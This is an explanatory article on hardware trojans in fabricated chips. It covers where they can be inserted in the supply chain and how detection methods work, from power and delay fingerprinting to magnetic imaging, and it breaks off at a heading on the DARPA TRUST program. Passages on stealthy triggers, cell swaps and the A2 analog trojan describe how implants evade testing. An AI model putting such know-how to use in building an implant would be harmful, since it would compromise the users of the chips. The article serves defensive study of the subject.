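# Detecting hardware trojans in fabricated chips by imaging and teardown

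## How chips are made and what a hardware trojan is

A hardware trojan is a malicious change to a computer chip's circuitry, made during design, manufacture or transport. The attacker keeps it small or inconspicuous enough that the chip still passes its tests. Once active, it can leak encryption keys, give an outsider control of the machine or stop the chip from working. No software update can remove it. *Formal Security Guarantees for Trustworthy Hardware Supply Chains* (Sisejkovic, Reimann and colleagues, 2023), a study commissioned by Germany's federal cybersecurity innovation agency, defines trojans to include removed or bypassed circuits as well as added ones. The definition also requires intent, since the same change made unintentionally is a manufacturing fault.

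To search a finished chip for trojans, inspectors can grind it down layer by layer and photograph each layer with an electron microscope, but the grinding destroys the chip. They can image an intact chip with X-rays or infrared light, though these usually show less detail. They can also compare the chip's power use or timing with that of a chip they trust, which requires no imaging.

The concern goes back to *High Performance Microchip Supply* (2005), a report by a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense. Chip manufacturing was moving out of the United States. The task force expected 59 factories for 300-millimetre wafers, then the newest kind, to exist worldwide by the end of 2005, only 16 of them in the United States. The Pentagon accounted for 1 to 2% of world chip demand, too little to influence manufacturers. The task force warned that "Trojan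 horses" could turn up in foreign-made chips inside weapons. It wrote that "trust cannot be added to integrated circuits after fabrication" and that neither electrical testing nor reverse engineering could reliably detect a compromised chip.

That last claim has thin support. The appendix on the subject is a single slide by Randy Goodall of SEMATECH, an industry research consortium. Goodall argued that exhaustive signal testing is probably intractable, that any imaging would have to resolve individual devices and layers, and that the package and upper layers would swamp the signal. These points all concern non-destructive testing, and the slide does not cover teardown.

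DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, later tested the question experimentally in a program called TRUST, which scored methods by the share of changes they detected and the false alarms they raised. The Pentagon was never likely to solve the problem by building its own factory. The trade magazine Circuits Assembly reported that a later Defense Science Board task force found the capital cost unfeasible and asked for a strategy that does not rely only on trust.

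### The physical build

A chip starts as part of a wafer, a polished disc of very pure silicon that the factory later cuts into dies. Pure silicon conducts poorly, so the factory dopes it by adding small amounts of other elements, such as boron or phosphorus, to selected regions. These regions then conduct through either missing or surplus electrons. A transistor consists of two doped regions with a gate between them, and the voltage on the gate opens or closes the path from one region to the other. Insulating trenches separate neighbouring transistors. The doped regions and trenches lie in roughly the top micrometre of the silicon. The rest, more than half a millimetre thick on a fresh wafer, is mechanical support.

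Designers usually build digital chips from standard cells instead of drawing individual transistors. Each cell is a ready-made block of a few transistors that performs one logic function. An inverter, which turns a 1 into a 0 and vice versa, needs two transistors. The cells sit in rows on a grid, and filler cells that contain no logic fill the remaining sites.

The wiring sits above the transistors. Short metal plugs called contacts connect the transistors to the first metal layer, and vias connect each metal layer to the next. An advanced chip has a dozen or more metal layers, with the finest wires at the bottom and much wider ones for power at the top. The wiring determines which cell feeds which, so two chips with identical transistors can compute different things.

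The last step is to put the die in a package, which protects it and connects it to the outside. In high-performance processors, the die usually lies face down on solder bumps, with the back of the silicon facing up. An AI accelerator's package also holds stacks of memory dies next to the processor.

### From specification to delivery

Sisejkovic and colleagues trace a design through the several parties that handle it before it becomes a chip. The company that owns the design writes a specification, then describes the circuit's behaviour in code, using a hardware description language such as Verilog. Some of this code comes from outside vendors who sell ready-made blocks. At this stage, a dishonest employee or vendor can insert a trojan by adding a few lines of code.

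Synthesis software turns the text into a netlist, the list of components and their connections, by picking suitable cells from a library that matches the factory's process. An attacker can hide a trojan inside the library's cells, as Saravanan, Paria and colleagues (2026) did in *An Automated Framework for Generating Stealthy Cell-Embedded Hardware Trojans*. The netlist did not change, because it records which cells are used and how they connect but not what is inside them.

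Another program then places the cells on the grid and routes the wires. It outputs the layout file, a geometric drawing of every layer, usually in GDSII format. Many companies hire an external design house for this work. The design house sees the whole design and has a legitimate reason to add circuits, since it often inserts the test logic too.

The layout file goes to the factory, which uses it to make masks, the plates that carry each layer's pattern, and prints those patterns onto wafers. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) lists the people who could interfere around this hand-over: an interceptor who alters the file in transit, an intruder in the factory's file storage, and a single employee with access to intermediate files. The factory as a whole can alter far more, including the doping of individual transistors.

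A factory that wants to insert a trojan receives the chip's geometry without an explanation of what the circuit is for. Sisejkovic and colleagues therefore separate trojans that require reverse engineering from those that do not. An attacker who has worked out where a processor decodes its instructions can make it halt on one particular instruction sequence. Without that knowledge, an attacker can still insert a gate into a random wire, but the damage is unpredictable and there may be no effect at all. The attacker also has limited time. *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* (Trippel, Shin and colleagues, 2019) puts the usual turnaround at three months, and a late delivery could give the attacker away.

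As many as ten parties can come into contact with the chip during packaging, testing and delivery, according to Flashbots' *ZTEE2 Supply Chains*. These parties would struggle to alter the chip's circuit, but they can swap the chip or put something next to it.

A chip gets harder to alter as it moves from design to manufacturing. A researcher quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Chip Backdoors* considered a trojan much easier to insert in design code than at the factory. Similarly, according to *Information Flow Tracking Methods for Protecting Cyber-Physical Systems against Hardware Trojans* (2023), the earlier a trojan is inserted, the less it costs and the wider its effect.

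### Trigger, payload and the limits of testing

Most trojans in the research literature have a trigger, which detects some condition, and a payload, which does the harm when that condition occurs. For example, an attacker could add a small trigger circuit to a 64-bit processor to monitor the 64 wires of a data bus and output a 1 only when the bus carries one secret number. That output runs to the payload, which gives the current program administrator rights by changing the processor's record of them. Anyone who knows the number can write an ordinary program that loads it and takes over the machine, while the processor behaves as designed for everyone else.

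The trigger in this example needs very little circuitry compared with the billions of transistors in a large processor. It amounts to a 64-input AND gate, which can be built from 21 four-input gates, plus inverters wherever the secret number has a zero.

Functional testing means feeding inputs to a chip and checking the outputs. To be sure of hitting the secret number, a tester would have to try all 2^64 values, about 1.8 × 10^19. At a billion values per second, that takes about 585 years. A day of random tries at the same speed has about one chance in 214,000 of success. A thousand testers in parallel could try every value in seven months, but the attacker can require two secret numbers in a row. That takes a second comparator and one bit of memory, and it raises the number of combinations to 2^128, which the same thousand testers would need about 10^19 years to try. Each additional bit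 doubles the number of combinations and adds about one gate input to the trojan.

Production tests don't try every possible input. Engineers generate the tests from the netlist to check that each gate in it switches properly. A trojan that the factory added isn't in the netlist, so no test is designed to detect it.

Saravanan and colleagues tested their trojan-carrying cells in several ways, using four designs with 1,990 to 160,756 gates. Up to 100,000 random inputs triggered none of the trojans, but that is a light test and adds little to the arithmetic above. More interestingly, test generators built to trigger rare conditions also failed, as did software that compares netlists. Those tools work from the netlist, which contained no trace of the trojans. The experiment included no physical inspection.

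A trigger can also be a counter that fires after a set number of clock cycles, which makes the trojan a time bomb. Other triggers respond to temperature, voltage or a radio signal, and some trojans have no trigger and are always on. Trippel and colleagues describe a trade-off that early detection work depended on. A trigger complex enough to stay hidden during functional testing needs many gates, and many gates measurably change the chip's power use or timing. They also point to an analog attack that avoids this trade-off.

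### The physical forms of an implant

For an inspector, what a trojan does matters less than what it changes in the material.

Added cells are the form researchers have studied most. The attacker has to find empty sites for them, connect the trigger to the payload, and run a wire to the signal under attack, all without enlarging the die, which the customer would notice at once. Trippel and colleagues wrote software that counts the ways to do this in a given layout. They ran it on more than 60 layouts of three designs, protected by defences that fill up or crowd the free space. Some defences did nothing, and the effective ones still left tens to thousands of possible insertions. The software considers only geometry and does not test whether a factory employee could make one of these insertions on schedule and unnoticed.

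An attacker can also replace a cell with a different one of the same width from the same library. This swap needs no free space or new wiring, and one person with access to the layout file can make it. The more alike the two cells look, the harder the swap is to see in an image.

An attacker can cut or reroute a chip's metal wires while leaving every transistor in place, and an inspector who images only the transistor layer will miss the change. An attacker can also sabotage the wiring without adding any logic. The Defense Science Board noted that subtle shifts in the spacing between wires can drastically shorten a component's life.

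Altered doping is harder still to see, because it changes how a transistor behaves electrically and leaves all the visible shapes as they were.

Small analog parts can replace a large digital trigger. The best-known example is A2, a trojan in which a capacitor gains a little charge each time a chosen wire switches, then slowly leaks it. An attacker needs only ordinary user software to make the wire switch often enough in a short time that the capacitor's voltage crosses a threshold and activates the payload. Trippel and colleagues called A2 the stealthiest and most controllable factory-stage attack demonstrated up to 2019.

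Some unwanted functions are part of the design itself, such as an undocumented command that opens the chip's debugging port. In these cases the factory builds exactly what the layout file specifies, so comparing the chip with the file will not reveal the unwanted function.

Finally, an attacker can add a part to the package or the circuit board without changing the die. The German research institute IHP tried this for the country's Federal Office for Information Security, according to idw's *Threat from Hardware Trojans* (2024). Its engineers hid additional chips under the coils and capacitors of a laptop's mainboard. The chips were barely noticeable under a microscope, and even on X-ray, because the components above them contain so many metal layers. Solder points and extra conductor tracks could reveal them, but chips attached with thin aluminium wires were almost invisible.

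### With and without a trusted layout

How hard the search is depends above all on who designed the chip.

In one situation, the buyer designed the chip but distrusts the factory. The buyer then has a trusted layout file, and an inspector can look for trojans by comparing the chip with it. The inspector doesn't need to understand the circuit, because any difference that the manufacturing process can't explain is suspicious. Trippel and colleagues assume this situation, as do Dorschel and colleagues and much of the research on chip imaging. But if the cell library comes from the suspected factory, a trojan inside a cell may already be in the layout, and the finished chip will match it.

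In the other situation, the supplier also designed the chip. Buyers of commercial processors are normally in this position, including a Chinese buyer of Nvidia's H20 accelerator. They have no trusted layout to compare the chip against. The supplier could provide its layout, but a match would prove only that the factory built what the supplier designed. Comparing several copies of the chip exposes one that was tampered with but misses a function that all of them share. To find such a function, the buyer has to reconstruct the netlist from images, work out what the circuits do and decide which of them should not be there.

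Even a complete reconstruction of a chip might not settle whether it contains a backdoor, because people can agree about the circuits and still disagree about the intent behind them. This happened with Spectre and Meltdown, two serious processor vulnerabilities. Maarten Bron of the security company Riscure pointed out in *Chip Backdoors* that some people regard them as unforeseen results of old design choices and others as backdoors.

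### What the public record holds

No one has publicly confirmed a case of a chip factory inserting a trojan into a customer's design. In 2023, Sisejkovic and colleagues knew of no confirmed real-world hardware trojan of any kind, and *Adding Backdoors at the Chip Level* (Schneier, 2018) reproduces a research abstract that contains the same statement. The only trojans known for certain to exist in silicon are ones that researchers built as demonstrations.

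The lack of publicly reported cases is only weak evidence that there are none. A thorough search destroys the chip and requires expensive equipment, so few people conduct one, and Sisejkovic and colleagues doubt that a company that found a trojan would announce it. On the other hand, an attacker who can get in through software or design code has little reason to tamper with chips at the factory, so real cases may be rare.

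Some alleged cases rest only on rumour. In September 2007 Israeli jets bombed a suspected nuclear site in Syria, and a supposedly modern Syrian radar gave no warning. Bloggers speculated that its commercial processors contained a backdoor. *The Hunt for the Kill Switch* (Adee, 2008) reported this as speculation, and no public evidence has since confirmed it. The article also reported an anonymous US defence contractor's claim that a "European chip maker" had built a remote kill switch into its processors. The magazine could not confirm the claim, and even if it is true, the manufacturer would have altered its own product.

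The other well-known reports concern extra components in finished devices. In October 2018 Bloomberg reported that someone had planted tiny chips on Supermicro server motherboards. Government security agencies on both sides of the Atlantic found no evidence of this, according to New Electronics' *Trust no-one*. In October 2026 *В кошельках Trezor также обнаружены шпионские чипы* ("Spy chips also found in Trezor wallets"; Antipov, 2026) reported spy chips in Trezor's hardware wallets, small devices that guard the keys to cryptocurrency. Antipov wrote that the manufacturer had denied the problem, although it had received proof two months earlier. A spy chip inside a wallet is much more like IHP's hidden chips on the laptop board than like a factory's change to a customer's die.

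## Power fingerprints against golden chips: the IBM study of 2007

A trojan uses electricity even before it is triggered. Its gates leak a little current whenever the chip has power, and its trigger circuit must keep monitoring the chip's signals. In 2007 Dakshi Agrawal, Selçuk Baktir, Deniz Karakoyunlu, Pankaj Rohatgi and Berk Sunar, researchers at IBM and Worcester Polytechnic Institute, proposed looking for that extra current. *Trojan Detection using IC Fingerprinting* adapted a known attack on encryption chips that works out a chip's secret key from recordings of its power use. Engineers call power use, timing, heat and radio emission side channels because they reveal something about a chip's operation outside its normal outputs.

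### The golden-chip procedure

DSTO, Australia's defence research organisation at the time, set out the procedure in a review of detection methods. The buyer takes a random sample of chips from a batch, runs the same calculations on each one and records the side channel. Once the recordings are consistent, the buyer tears down every sampled chip to confirm it contains no trojan. The measurements must come first because the teardown destroys the chip. The chips that pass are the golden chips, and their recordings become the batch's fingerprint. The buyer then runs the same calculations on the remaining chips and rejects any whose recordings fall outside the fingerprint's range.

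Fingerprinting lets the buyer check thousands of chips by tearing down only a few. This matters most when the factory has put the trojan into only some of them. Ashok, Turner and colleagues (2022), in *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning*, point out that a factory could do this with a second set of masks if the target were valuable enough. If 5% of the chips carry the trojan, a buyer who tears down ten has a 60% chance of finding only clean ones. The buyer can then compare the rest against the fingerprints of those ten, and the infected 5% may stand out.

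The buyer also has to choose which calculations the chips run. Agrawal's team saw this as one of the main difficulties, according to *HOST Hardware Trojans III* (2017), a University of New Mexico lecture that covers the study. The tests must be few enough to run on every chip but still exercise most of the circuit, because a trojan connected to an idle block adds little to the recording.

### Separating the trojan from ordinary variation

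No two chips from the same design draw exactly the same current. Small differences in transistor dimensions and doping make one chip leak more than another, and this process variation can be much larger than a trojan's contribution. The current that an inspector records from chip number i at time t has four parts:

r_i(t) = s(t) + p_i(t) + m(t) + τ(t)

Here s(t) is the current that every chip of this design draws during the calculation. Process variation, p_i(t), is chip i's deviation from s(t), and it stays the same each time the inspector repeats the calculation. Measurement noise, m(t), differs from one recording to the next. The trojan's current, τ(t), is zero in a clean chip.

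The inspector can shrink m(t) by averaging many recordings of the same chip, and can remove s(t) by subtracting the average of the golden chips. Process variation and the trojan signal remain, so the task, as UNM puts it, is to find that signal inside process noise.

Agrawal's team did this with a technique called subspace projection. A recording with 5,000 time points is a list of 5,000 numbers, so it can be treated as a point in a space with 5,000 dimensions. The golden chips' recordings form a cloud that is much wider in some directions than in others. A leaky chip, for example, draws extra current throughout the recording, so all its numbers go up together. Much of the process variation therefore lies along a few directions, and the clean chips hardly differ in the others.

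To find these directions, the inspector computes how strongly each pair of time points varies together across the golden chips. The eigenvectors of the resulting covariance matrix are the directions v_k, and the eigenvalues λ_k are the amounts of variation along them. This is the Karhunen-Loève expansion, which in this setting amounts to principal component analysis. For a suspect chip, the inspector subtracts the golden average g from its recording r and calculates a score for each quiet direction:

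z_k = v_k · (r − g) / √λ_k

Each score is the chip's distance from the golden average along one direction, in standard deviations. The inspector flags the chip if any score exceeds a chosen limit, such as three. A trojan that switches at its own times is unlikely to match the pattern of process variation exactly, so some of its current shows up in the directions where golden chips vary little.

The method needs a reasonable number of golden chips, though more golden chips mean more teardowns. Ten chips can reveal at most nine directions of variation, however long the recording. All the other directions show no variation, but for some of them this is only because the sample is small, and a new clean chip may well deviate there and cause a false alarm.

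### A worked example

If a chip draws 1,000 milliamps, a trojan that adds 0.01% draws 0.1 milliamps. If process variation has a standard deviation of 3%, or 30 milliamps, and the noise in a single recording is 10 milliamps, the trojan's current is a hundredth of the noise and a three-hundredth of the variation between chips.

Averaging recordings divides the random noise by the square root of their number, so a million recordings reduce it from 10 milliamps to 0.01, a tenth of the trojan's current. If each recording takes ten microseconds, the measurement takes ten seconds. Averaging doesn't remove errors from slow temperature drift or a badly calibrated instrument, because they don't vary randomly from one recording to the next.

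Averaging repeated recordings of the same chip doesn't reduce the 30 milliamps of process variation, because the chip has the same deviation in every recording. Averaging across different chips would reduce it, but very slowly. To detect a difference of 0.1 milliamps between a clean group and an infected group at three standard deviations, an inspector would need about 1.6 million chips in each group and would already have to know which group each chip belonged to.

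The projection works better because it compares the same chip's current at different moments. Suppose the trojan switches at moment A and rests at moment B, and that an average clean chip draws 1,000 milliamps at both. A clean chip that draws 3% more than average draws 1,030 milliamps at both. The difference between A and B is zero for both clean chips, but 0.1 milliamps for an infected chip.

In real chips, different transistors are active at A and at B, and each has its own deviation, so A and B don't share all of the variation. If the unshared part has a standard deviation of even 1 milliamp, or 0.1% of the chip's current, it hides the trojan again. For the trojan to stand out by three standard deviations in this one comparison, that standard deviation would have to be below 0.033 milliamps. A long recording helps by allowing many such comparisons, but the inspector doesn't know in advance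 when the trojan will switch.

### What the simulations found

Agrawal's team tested the method on circuits for two encryption schemes, AES and RSA. Some of their trojans counted clock cycles and others compared signals with a preset value. According to UNM, the trojans ranged from 10% down to 0.01% of the chip's size, and the levels of process variation were plus or minus 2%, 5% and 7.5%. The team concluded that it could detect trojans three to four orders of magnitude smaller than the main circuit, or 0.1% to 0.01% of its size.

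These results all came from power simulations. The team measured no physical chips and assumed that averaging would remove measurement noise.

A year later, Jin and Makris (2008), in *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Path Delay Fingerprint*, called the study a significant milestone but described limits to its results. They wrote that simply comparing power use was not enough in the RSA circuits, where the trojans took up 0.01% to 1.4% of the area. The projection worked when the trojan was fairly large and process variation fairly low, but at 7.5% variation, they wrote, small trojans could escape detection. *A Survey Report on Hardware Trojan Detection by Multiple-Parameter Side-Channel Analysis* (2023) similarly describes a related power method as fast for large numbers of chips but suited to small process variation.

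A percentage can also make the result sound better than it is. The trigger described earlier, which checks a 64-bit bus for one secret number, needs about 21 four-input gates, or 0.01% of a circuit with 210,000 gates. In a chip with a hundred million gates, 0.01% is 10,000 gates, enough for more than 400 such triggers, so a method with that sensitivity would miss a single trigger.

One remedy is to reduce the current drawn by the rest of the chip. DSTO describes a technique by Banga and Hsiao (2009), who held a circuit's inputs steady until the genuine logic settled, changed them, and looked for activity in regions that should have been idle. If the background current falls from 1,000 milliamps to 10, a trojan drawing 0.1 milliamps goes from 0.01% of that current to 1%. The smallest trojan that Rad, Plusquellic and Tehranipoor (2008) could detect from brief changes in the supply current had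 three gates, again in a simulation of a standard benchmark circuit.

Inspectors can also look at leakage. UNM gives the power use of a chip as

P = (½CV² + QV) · f · N + I·V

where V is the supply voltage, C the capacitance that the circuit charges, Q the charge lost to brief short circuits during switching, f the clock frequency, N the amount of switching and I the leakage current. Slowing the clock shrinks the first term and leaves the second. Every gate contributes to leakage whether or not it switches, including the gates of a dormant trojan.

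Aarestad, Acharyya, Rad and Plusquellic (2010) tried this on 45 real chips made in IBM's 65 nm process. Each chip had a grid of 4,000 small test cells in an area of about 0.2 square millimetres, and a cell could switch on a small extra current to imitate a trojan. The team measured the steady current at four power connections at once, since a trojan draws most of its current through the nearest ones. They tested nine positions on each chip at ten current levels, from 8 to 62 microamps, and collected 4,050 recordings with an imitation trojan and 45 without.

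The team then plotted the current at each connection against the current at every other, fitted a line through the clean chips, and flagged any point more than three standard deviations from it. At first the clean chips were widely scattered, partly because the resistance of their power wiring differed. The team corrected for this by switching on known currents in calibration circuits, and then detected the imitation trojans on more of the chips. The measurements and process variation were real, but the trojans were only adjustable leaks, with no trigger or payload. The calibration circuits also have to be built into the chip, so a dishonest factory would be making them too.

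### Measuring delays instead of power

The total current is summed over the whole chip, so the same trojan is harder to detect in a larger chip. Signal delay is more local because, as UNM's *HOST Hardware Trojans II* (2018) explains, only the components along a path affect the time a signal takes to travel it. An extra gate on a path of twenty gates slows that path noticeably, even if the chip has a billion other gates.

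Jin and Makris tested this idea in simulation on a small circuit for DES, an older encryption standard, with the area of 3,147 simple gates in a 130 nm process. They generated 163 test patterns and recorded the delay at each of the circuit's 64 outputs, which gave 10,432 delays per chip. They simulated 990 clean chips and 800 infected ones, with delays varying by up to 7.5% either way. For each output, they reduced the 163 delays to three numbers and drew the smallest convex shape that enclosed the clean chips. They treated a chip as suspicious if it fell far outside any of the 64 shapes.

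Three of their four trojans were comparators the size of four gates, or 0.13% of the circuit, placed near the input, in the middle and near the output. Each could alter a signal, so it put an extra gate in that signal's path, and the method detected all three. The fourth trojan, a counter, was six times as large but only read a signal. It slowed the wire slightly by adding electrical load, and the method detected 36% of the chips that carried it. An attacker who knows about delay tests would prefer a trojan that only reads signals, for example one that leaks a key by radio.

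The perfect score for the comparators is also partly due to the setup. Each simulated chip had its own cell library, so every copy of a given cell on that chip was fast or slow by the same amount. In real chips, neighbouring copies differ. All 990 clean chips went into drawing the shapes, which left none for measuring the false-alarm rate.

Measuring such small delays on a physical chip requires extra circuitry. Li and Lach (2008) added a second register beside each ordinary one and ran it from a slightly shifted clock. They changed the shift in steps of 10 to 100 picoseconds until the two registers disagreed, which let them work out how long the signal took to arrive. Ismari and colleagues (2016) used an on-chip timer with a resolution of about 25 picoseconds and compared the measurements with a simulation of the clean design. They averaged each path's delay over many chips to reduce random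 variation while preserving any delay caused by a trojan that all the chips carry.

### Electromagnetic and magnetic measurements

Delay tests can locate a change but need circuitry inside the chip. Ashok and colleagues warn that an attacker at the factory could tamper with this circuitry, so they prefer to measure from outside the chip.

The usual tool is a small electromagnetic probe, moved across the running chip. The probe responds mainly to the currents beneath it, so its signal contains little of the chip's other activity. Ashok and colleagues put the resolution of a good probe at 60 micrometres. Such a probe also follows changes up to several gigahertz, but measures only one spot at a time.

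In backscattering, the inspector sends a radio signal at the chip and records the reflection. The chip's impedance, its resistance to alternating current, changes as transistors switch, which alters the reflection. Added circuitry also changes the impedance. *ChipletQuake* (2025) measured impedance from inside the package of an FPGA made of several dies. An FPGA is a chip whose logic the user can configure after manufacture, so researchers can load a clean circuit and then the same circuit with a trojan. The study placed its sensor on one die and an AES circuit on the neighbouring die. It compared 500 recordings of the infected circuit with 500 clean reference recordings, and checked the result by comparing a second clean set with the same reference. The method distinguished the infected circuit without any signal connection to it, but still needed the clean reference.

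Ashok and colleagues used a quantum diamond microscope, which produces a picture of the magnetic field above the chip. They laid a thin piece of diamond, four millimetres wide, directly on the die. Defects near the diamond's surface, called nitrogen-vacancy centres, glow red under a green laser. The glow dims at certain microwave frequencies, which shift with the local magnetic field. A camera records the glow across the diamond while the microwave frequency changes, and software turns the recording into a magnetic image of 600 by 600 pixels, each about 6 micrometres wide. The image shows the chip's power wiring, because wires that supply busier regions carry more current. Each image takes one to five minutes of averaging.

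The tests used a real chip, a Xilinx Artix-7 FPGA with its package opened. The researchers locked the clean circuit in place and added trojan logic only in the space around it, as an attacker at a factory would have to do. The smallest trigger they could detect took up 0.5% of the total logic, which would be 5,000 gates in a circuit of a million. That share is fifty times the smallest in the IBM simulations, but it comes from measurements.

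The diamond also has to be close to the wires, since a magnetic image blurs with distance. In a processor mounted face down, the full thickness of the silicon lies between the diamond and the wiring unless the inspector thins the silicon. Ashok's team excluded analog trojans, altered doping and changes made only to the wiring from its study.

FPGAs make these experiments affordable and allow measurements on real silicon. However, the trojans are configurations that a researcher loads, and they use transistors already on the chip. A trojan inserted at the factory would add transistors and therefore leakage, so Ashok's team expects trojans in custom chips to be easier to detect. On the other hand, a researcher who loads the design with and without the trojan onto the same FPGA avoids the variation between chips that a buyer would face.

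### Methods that claim to need no golden chip

A golden chip, or an accurate simulation of one, is often difficult to get in practice, according to *A comprehensive survey of physical and logic testing techniques* (Mukherjee, Rajendran and Chakraborty, 2022). Several groups have tried to detect trojans without a golden chip.

Ashok and colleagues gave their software unlabelled magnetic images. A neural network reduced each image to a few numbers, and a clustering program sorted these into groups. The researchers used the chips' identities only to check the result. A buyer could use this method on a mixed batch and tear down one chip from each group. If every chip carries the same trojan, though, the program has no difference to sort them by.

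Tahghigh and Salmani (2026), in *Reference-Free Spectral Analysis of EM Side-Channels for Always-on Hardware Trojan Detection*, tried to recognise a trojan from one device's emissions alone. They recorded 500 electromagnetic traces of an AES circuit with a trojan and 500 without. The trojan had no trigger and continuously leaked bits of the key by switching eight small memory elements on and off, in a pattern that looked random to anyone who didn't know the code.

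The researchers cut each trace into short windows, calculated the frequencies present in each, and repeated this with windows of different lengths. A statistical program then counted the distinct clusters in the data at each length. For the clean circuit, the count was higher with short windows and fell as the windows grew longer. For the infected circuit, it stayed lower, at around three over much of the range. Their explanation is that a circuit goes through different phases of work, which show up at different time scales, while a trojan that is always on adds a constant signal that drowns out those differences.

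Tahghigh and Salmani tested one trojan in one design, set no threshold and reported no false-alarm rate. They recognised the infected circuit by its "fewer and more stable" clusters, but they had a clean version to compare it with. A buyer with a single unknown chip would have to decide how few clusters indicate a trojan, and a clean circuit that does the same thing all the time might look infected.

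*Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans* (2026) describes a method that also sorts electromagnetic measurements into clusters and looks for anomalies, to detect trojans with triggers. These are harder to detect than trojans that are always on, because they may switch far less before they are triggered. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) instead proposes software that learns the normal power use of harmless devices and flags anything unusual. It needs no examples of trojans, but it still needs golden chips, since the devices it learns from must be known to be harmless.

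### Dormant implants and the A2 design

Side-channel tests have an advantage over functional tests because they don't need to set off the trojan. DSTO considered them the most likely of the methods it reviewed to find a trojan, because the trigger changes the chip's behaviour whether or not the payload ever runs. An attacker can make this change smaller by connecting the trigger to signals that rarely change, so that it draws almost no power beyond leakage, instead of to a busy data bus, where it would switch constantly. UNM describes a proposal by Salmani, Tehranipoor and Plusquellic (2009) to add dummy memory elements to a design so that rarely changing signals change more often during testing. This makes a trojan's gates switch at least partly, which is enough for a test that measures brief changes in current.

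A2, the analog trojan published in 2016, is still hard to catch. In *T-TER*, Trippel, Shin and colleagues (2019) count only two added cells, a capacitor and a logic gate. They wrote that side-channel analysis can detect only deviations larger than process variation, and that they knew of no single technique that reliably detected or prevented A2. In a chip with a billion cells, two cells are 0.0000002% of the total, about 1/50,000 of the smallest share in the IBM simulations. A delay test has a better chance in principle, because the size of the chip matters less. But the tester has to measure the right path, and a trigger that only draws a little charge from a wire resembles the counter that Jin and Makris usually missed.

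Trippel's team turned to prevention, proposing guard wires beside a chip's most sensitive wires so that an attacker has nowhere to connect. After manufacture, an inspector would send a pulse down each guard wire and time the reflections to check that nobody had moved or cut it. The team estimated the overhead at about 1%. They evaluated the method on chip layouts in software. The guard wires have to be in the design before it goes to the factory.

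A clean chip can also produce an unusual signal. Mukherjee and colleagues note that an inspector who sees such a signal will find it hard to prove that a trojan caused it. If measurements are normally distributed, a single test with a limit of three standard deviations in both directions flags about 27 of every 10,000 clean chips. Someone would then have to tear down those chips or throw them away. Process variation grows as transistors shrink, which makes this problem worse.

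### When every chip carries the implant

The simplest way for a factory to insert a trojan is to change the one set of masks it uses for the whole order. Every chip then carries the trojan, including the sample from which the buyer takes the fingerprint. If the teardown misses it, the other infected chips pass the test because they match the fingerprint.

The fingerprint therefore can't be more trustworthy than the teardown behind it, which DSTO identifies as the method's obvious difficulty. A trojan can consist of as few as two gates, so the teardown has to cover the whole chip down to individual gates. A buyer without a trusted layout file may have nothing clean to compare the torn-down chips with. UNM's *HOST Hardware Trojans I* (2018) makes the same point about trojans in design code from an outside vendor, where every chip has the trojan and no golden model exists.

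A buyer who owns the design can partly avoid the need for a trusted chip by using simulation. The averaging method of Ismari and colleagues can, in principle, reveal a trojan that is present in every chip, because its reference is a simulated design. Tahghigh and Salmani describe a similar approach by He and colleagues (2017), who compared a chip's electromagnetic emissions with a simulation based on trusted design code, though the trojan was already active in their tests. The simulation's error in predicting a real chip's delays or emissions must be smaller than the change the trojan causes. The simulation also depends on models of the factory's transistors, which the factory normally supplies.

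Researchers have also proposed comparing a chip with its own earlier behaviour. If an inspector takes a clean circuit through the same sequence of states twice, it should draw the same current both times. A hidden counter would have advanced between the two runs, so the current would differ. This method needs no second chip and works even if the whole batch is infected, but it would miss a trojan that only compares a signal with a secret number, because that trojan has no memory and would draw the same current both times.

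## The DARPA TRUST program, 2007 to 2011

In 2007 DARPA started TRUST in Integrated Circuits, a program of three one-year phases. A power fingerprint is only as reliable as the teardown it depends on, and nobody had yet measured how reliable teardowns were. One team hid changes in test chips, other teams searched for them, and a separate laboratory counted the changes found and the false alarms. According to *TRUST*, DARPA's summary of the program, nobody had used such measurements in chip design or manufacturing before.

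In *DARPA “TRUST in IC’s” Effort* (2007), Dean Collins, deputy director of DARPA's microsystems office, assumed that the adversary was a state with a modern chip industry, skilled staff and plenty of time. He also repeated the Defense Science Board's warning that nobody could rely on reverse engineering to find unwanted changes. He put it less strongly in Defense One's *Building trust into integrated circuits* (2008), saying that companies could already take a chip apart and report very specifically what was in it, but that this could take six months. DARPA wanted the same answer much sooner, as a number that officials could weigh against price and availability when buying chips.

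### Tasks and teams

Collins (2008), in *Trust in Integrated Circuits*, divided the work into three tasks, according to which part of the process the buyer distrusts.

In the factory task, the buyer trusts the layout file but not the factory. The inspector must recover the finished chip's structure and compare it with the file. Collins expected a combination of teardown and non-destructive measurement. The chips had features of 90 nm or less and nine or more layers. The inspectors could delayer only one chip, so they had no spare if they damaged a layer.

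In the design task, the buyer distrusts the software or the ready-made blocks that went into the design. Collins thought this was perhaps the hardest of the three. Commercial design tools check that a circuit does everything in its specification, but generally not that it does nothing else. The tools are also proprietary, contain millions of lines of code, and may contact their vendor over the internet while running. Collins suggested running the same design through different vendors' tools and looking for differences.

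The remaining task concerned FPGAs, which a user configures by loading a file called a bitstream. The vendor's software generates this file, and Collins knew of no way to verify it without the vendor. He wanted methods to confirm that a bitstream contained the specified functions and no others, that it had loaded correctly and that nobody had changed it later. An FPGA's integrity also depends on the vendor's silicon, which, according to *The Integrity of FPGA Designs*, poses the same challenges as a custom chip.

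MIT's Lincoln Laboratory devised the malicious changes, the Information Sciences Institute (ISI) of the University of Southern California produced the test chips, and Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory scored the results. Raytheon led a group of companies that worked on all three tasks, and Luna Innovations worked on FPGAs. An X-ray team made up of ISI, the microscope maker Xradia, Stanford and Argonne National Laboratory worked on the factory task. ISI therefore supplied the test chips and also belonged to a team that searched for changes. Collins did not describe how DARPA separated the two roles.

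The qualifying round began in January 2008. As Adee reported, DARPA sent three contractors four identical copies of a chip with malicious circuitry in it and gave them until the end of May to find as much as they could.

### Why DARPA scored individual transistors

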